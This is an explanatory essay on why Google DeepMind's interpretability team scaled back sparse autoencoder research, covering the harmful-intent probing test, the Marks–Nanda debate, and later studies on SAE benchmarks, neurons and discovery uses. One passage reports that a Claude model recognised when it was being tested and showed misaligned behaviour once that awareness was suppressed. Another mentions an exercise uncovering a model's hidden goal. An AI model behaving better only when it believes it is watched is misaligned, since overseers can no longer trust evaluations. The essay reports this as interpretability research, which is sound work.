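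The best single SAE unit scored lower. Training the SAEs further on chat data helped, and the best unit then came close in some cases. Probes with five or more units closed most of the gap. They were almost perfect on familiar data but did slightly worse on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

Some of the loss came from the SAEs' imperfect reconstruction of the activations. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, the probe scored only 0.0018 lower on familiar test data but 0.048 lower on out-of-distribution data, which had different jailbreaks.

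The test was harder on SAEs than it looks. The linear probe scored 0.999, so an SAE could at best tie. SAEs had also helped the linear probe. While preparing the data, the team found that an SAE unit for question marks was very good at separating the harmful examples from the harmless ones, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this clue and others like it, which a linear probe would presumably have learned. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose work the team cites, had found such clues with simpler methods, so SAEs may not have been essential for this either.

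### Why the team stopped

These results alone weren't enough to change the team's plans, so the similar failures it cited from elsewhere also matter. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that SAE probes rarely beat ordinary probes across many datasets. Farrell and colleagues had got poor results using SAEs for unlearning (making a model forget dangerous knowledge), as had Wu and colleagues for steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). Apollo Research had found linear probes better at detecting deception. But an Anthropic study had found that SAEs had a small advantage at detecting misuse of biology.

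These studies are less independent of the decision than they seem. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two of the five people who wrote the Kantamneni study, also signed the DeepMind post. That doesn't make the data worse, but counting the study and the team's conclusion as separate opinions partly counts the same people twice.

The DeepMind team thought SAEs were unlikely to be a "gamechanger any time soon" and that the field had probably invested too much in them. But it said it was not giving up on them and expected them to remain useful in some situations, especially for exploring behaviour nobody yet understands. The team also doubted whether models contain a set of "true concepts" for any method to find, but had no experiment that could settle this.

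### Marks's objection and Nanda's reply

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the test didn't measure whether SAEs do what they are meant to do. Even if an SAE broke a model's activity perfectly into understandable concepts, Marks argued, a probe using a few of its units might not generalise to new data any better than an ordinary probe. Marks thought the team had instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Marks found the results valuable, but thought they mostly showed the limits of interpretability in general, on a task where there had been little reason to expect it to help.

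The team had already partly conceded this in the same post, saying that in hindsight it was much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

The disagreement is about how often a good SAE would fail such a test. Suppose a bad SAE fails 90% of the time. If a good one fails only 20%, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 against SAEs. If Marks is right and a good SAE also usually fails, say 60% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5.

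Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that his change of mind rested on many things besides this test:

- Several attempts to use SAEs on practical tasks had failed.
- SAEs had many known flaws. In absorption, for example, a unit for words beginning with S might stay silent on "short" because a more specific unit has taken over.
- The few successes seemed niche or contrived, or were only about discovering things. If SAEs were as good as people hoped, he thought, good uses should have been easier to find.

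He also held that detecting harmful intent was an important task, so losing to a linear probe on it counted against SAEs whatever the reason, though his own team disagreed about how much.

Many weak results can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Four independent failures, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would give a combined ratio of about 5. But the failures in probing, unlearning and steering may share a cause. In each case the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and could make labelled examples of it, and supervised methods such as linear probes are designed for that situation. If that explains all four failures, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one failure.

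The explanation doesn't cover the flaws Nanda listed. A unit that stays inactive when it should be active is a fault in the SAE, whatever the SAE is used for, and Marks agreed that such faults should lower people's opinion of SAEs specifically.

How far that opinion should fall depends on what someone had hoped SAEs would do. Marks realised during the exchange that many people had seen them as a step towards a complete and accurate list of everything a model computes, which could then be searched for danger. He thought those people had a lot to reconsider. He had never expected that much and was content to treat SAEs as a sophisticated way of clustering activations.

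Marks saw most of the value of interpretability in cases where labelled data can't isolate the problem. He and his colleagues had earlier used SAE units to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. They did this without any labelled examples that separated gender from profession. The result later looked weaker, because deleting gendered words also worked well. Another commenter doubted that such cases would come up often, since people willing to put that much effort into interpretability could create the missing data instead. The harmful-intent test doesn't bear on this dispute, because it supplied thousands of labelled examples.

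### The December 2025 account

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues gave two broad kinds of reason for the team's wider move towards practical problems. They were disappointed with parts of the field's record, including SAEs, and rapid AI progress had created new problems and opportunities.

The DeepMind team said it had made tactical errors with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with few units, without knowing how accurate an SAE had to be to be useful. The team felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make models interpretable, and far more once it tried practical tasks. It thus admitted that the work went slowly, partly because of its own approach.

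Their main example of an opportunity came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When interpretability researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The example also counts against SAEs, because they did no better than the simpler method of finding the direction from contrasting examples.

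The team wrote that it had cut back SAE research because the technique didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's investment, "not because we thought the technique was useless". It also thought researchers could have far more impact by studying models that reason at length before answering, because few people had done so. Both would be reasons to move staff even if SAEs were slowly improving.

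In the post, Nanda and colleagues also deny that the team needed to prove itself useful to Google, and say they have a lot of freedom to pursue long-term work. They would probably say this even if it were untrue, but the March post supports them, since it gives detailed technical reasons for the move and mentions no instruction from management.

The March post is better evidence of why the team changed its mind, because it dates from the time of the decision and is mostly about results. By December the team had spent months on its new projects and had some reason to present the change as a move towards something better.

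Later that month Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a large set of SAEs and related tools for its open Gemma 3 models. The company would be unlikely to have trained new SAEs for outsiders to use if it considered them worthless. The release fits the team's stated intention to keep SAEs as a tool, but it doesn't mean the team had resumed trying to perfect them.

### What the decision adds

A reader who knows the March results and the studies behind them already has most of the evidence on Nanda's list. The decision mainly adds the team's judgement of how fixable the flaws were. The team had trained many SAEs and tried many ways of improving them, and it didn't expect a breakthrough soon. Some of that experience is public too, because the post describes several variations in training that made no clear difference. For this reader, the decision is a little extra evidence that SAE research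 would be too slow for DeepMind.

DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is stronger evidence about the team's alternatives, which the SAE papers don't cover, than about SAEs themselves. The team could study Google's newest models with Google's computing power, so its preference for other work is a poor guide for researchers who lack those resources.

A reader who has seen only a headline such as "DeepMind drops SAEs" should change their mind more than one who has read the results, because the decision is their only evidence about those results. They can reasonably infer that SAEs disappointed people who wanted them to succeed. But the headline omits that these people had hoped SAEs would transform interpretability, so the reader's most likely mistake is to conclude that SAEs don't work at all.

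### Random baselines and unreliable benchmarks

More evidence has appeared since the decision. For SAEs, the four claims about failure are that models don't contain sparse, meaningful units, that SAEs can't find such units, that SAEs won't find them in time, and that other work is a better use of researchers' time.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) reports a test in which four kinds of SAE were trained to recover 3,200 known concepts from artificial activations, with about 20 concepts active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some concepts were much more common than others, the SAEs rebuilt the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variation. But three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the concepts, nearly all of them common ones. One of the three was the Matryoshka SAE, which DeepMind's team had named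 as a hopeful sign in March 2025.

The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all the concepts were equally common. The results count against most current designs, but they suggest that design matters a lot, which fits "too slow" better than "unworkable". They can't count against the idea that models contain sparse, meaningful units, because Korznikov and colleagues built such units into the data.

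They then compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately weakened ones on real models, where nobody knows the right answer. In one weakened version, each unit's direction started random and had to stay close to there throughout training.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | SAE with near-random directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variation in activations accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a short description predicts when a unit is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
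| Detecting a concept with a single unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If an SAE with near-random directions can score this well, good scores don't show that an SAE has found a model's real concepts. But the directions were less random than "near-random" suggests. The rule required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, so a direction of length 1 could still contain a learned part of length 0.6. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the first score in the table fell to 0.58 and the last to around 0.6, although concept detection barely got worse.

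Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how people evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. That seems right, because the findings take away much of the evidence for SAEs but don't show that SAEs can't work. They should still lower the confidence of anyone who had relied on the evaluation scores.

The standard tests have other problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked the measures in SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE tests. Chanin repeated the measurements on the same SAE with different random seeds, compared scores with the truth on artificial data, and checked whether the scores distinguished SAEs from different stages of training. Two of the measures performed so badly that Chanin advises against them. The rest were noisier than researchers had assumed, and even the most reliable one, a form of sparse probing, separated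 variants of the same design poorly.

This mainly supports the claim that the work is too slow, since researchers can't improve SAEs quickly if they can't tell whether a new one is better than the last. It also supports the DeepMind team's complaint that it spent 2024 optimising the wrong measure. It has little bearing on the harmful-intent test, where the team found the gap between SAEs and linear probes using its own labelled data, not SAEBench.

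### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because they thought they couldn't make sense of a network's neurons, the units inside its layers. Several groups now dispute that belief.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies circuits, the small sets of parts that a model needs for a particular task. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly on problems like choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". Circuits made of SAE units were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers measured the neurons after the layer had combined their outputs. Measuring them before that step made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

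In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further and challenged the case for superposition itself. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field misread its best-known examples, including one he helped find. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. He calls this a rough figure from preliminary checks, and it depends on where one draws the line between one job and two.

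*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, gives more detailed measurements. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. So at any moment, only a small share of those neurons has much effect on the model's predictions.

That doesn't necessarily mean large models are easy to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within each family of standard models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per word as the smallest.

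Anthropic has also published work from its fellowship programme in favour of neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

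The last finding resembles DeepMind's 2025 result, although it involved neurons rather than SAE units. It fits Marks's view that the harmful-intent test showed the limits of interpretability in general more than those of SAEs.

The evidence on neurons mainly supports the fourth claim, that researchers have better things to do. An SAE takes a lot of computing power to train and only approximates the model, while neurons are already part of it. The evidence also weakens the theory of superposition, which was the original reason for building SAEs. But it supports the broader idea that networks contain sparse parts that people can understand, so it would have been a mistake to treat DeepMind's exit as evidence against that idea.

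### Discovering unknown concepts

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, makes the best argument that SAEs have not failed. They point out that the negative results come from tasks where researchers want to detect or change a concept they already know, such as harmful intent, while the positive results come from tasks where researchers are trying to find unknown concepts. For example, an SAE might reveal an unexpected pattern in medical records that predicts illness, or a bias that nobody had thought to check for.

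If they are right, the failures are evidence about one use of SAEs and hardly any about the other. DeepMind's team had said something similar in March 2025, when it praised SAEs for exploring mysterious behaviour, so supporters did not just invent the argument later as an excuse. But the argument makes SAEs less important than many had hoped. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody had anticipated.

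SAEs may not be the best tool for discovery either. In an exercise where researchers had to uncover a model's hidden goal, Marks found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning also worked well. Another participant in the exchange with Nanda thought it was unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than other methods, such as those that need less access to the model or fewer resources to set up.

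Anthropic still uses SAEs in this way. In a short note from June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson call them a "valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Anthropic's researchers usually start with a conversation where a model behaved worryingly and check which SAE units were active, such as ones for distress or for recognising a test. The interpretability team was doing this in the same year that it gave up the larger goal of breaking networks down completely. DeepMind's team also kept using SAEs after giving up its larger goal.

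SAEs are awkward to use because even a short conversation can activate thousands of units, many of them about grammar. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) similarly says that SAEs have taught the company a lot, but that researchers still have to interpret their output. It introduces a method that turns activations directly into text. If the method works well, Anthropic will have another reason to spend less time on SAEs, even though they have been useful.

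Der, Kamath and Thompson tried to fix the problem by training an SAE on the average of the activations in one turn of a conversation, so that it produces one short list of units for the whole turn. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare this with a standard SAE. It chose the new units as the better complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn from ten only 74% of the time with the new units, compared with 95% with the standard ones, which often stand for particular words or phrases.

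The improvement is some evidence against the claim that SAEs are unworkable, at least for exploring conversations. But the experiment compared one kind of SAE with another, so it doesn't show that either is better than asking a second model to read the conversation and summarise what went wrong.
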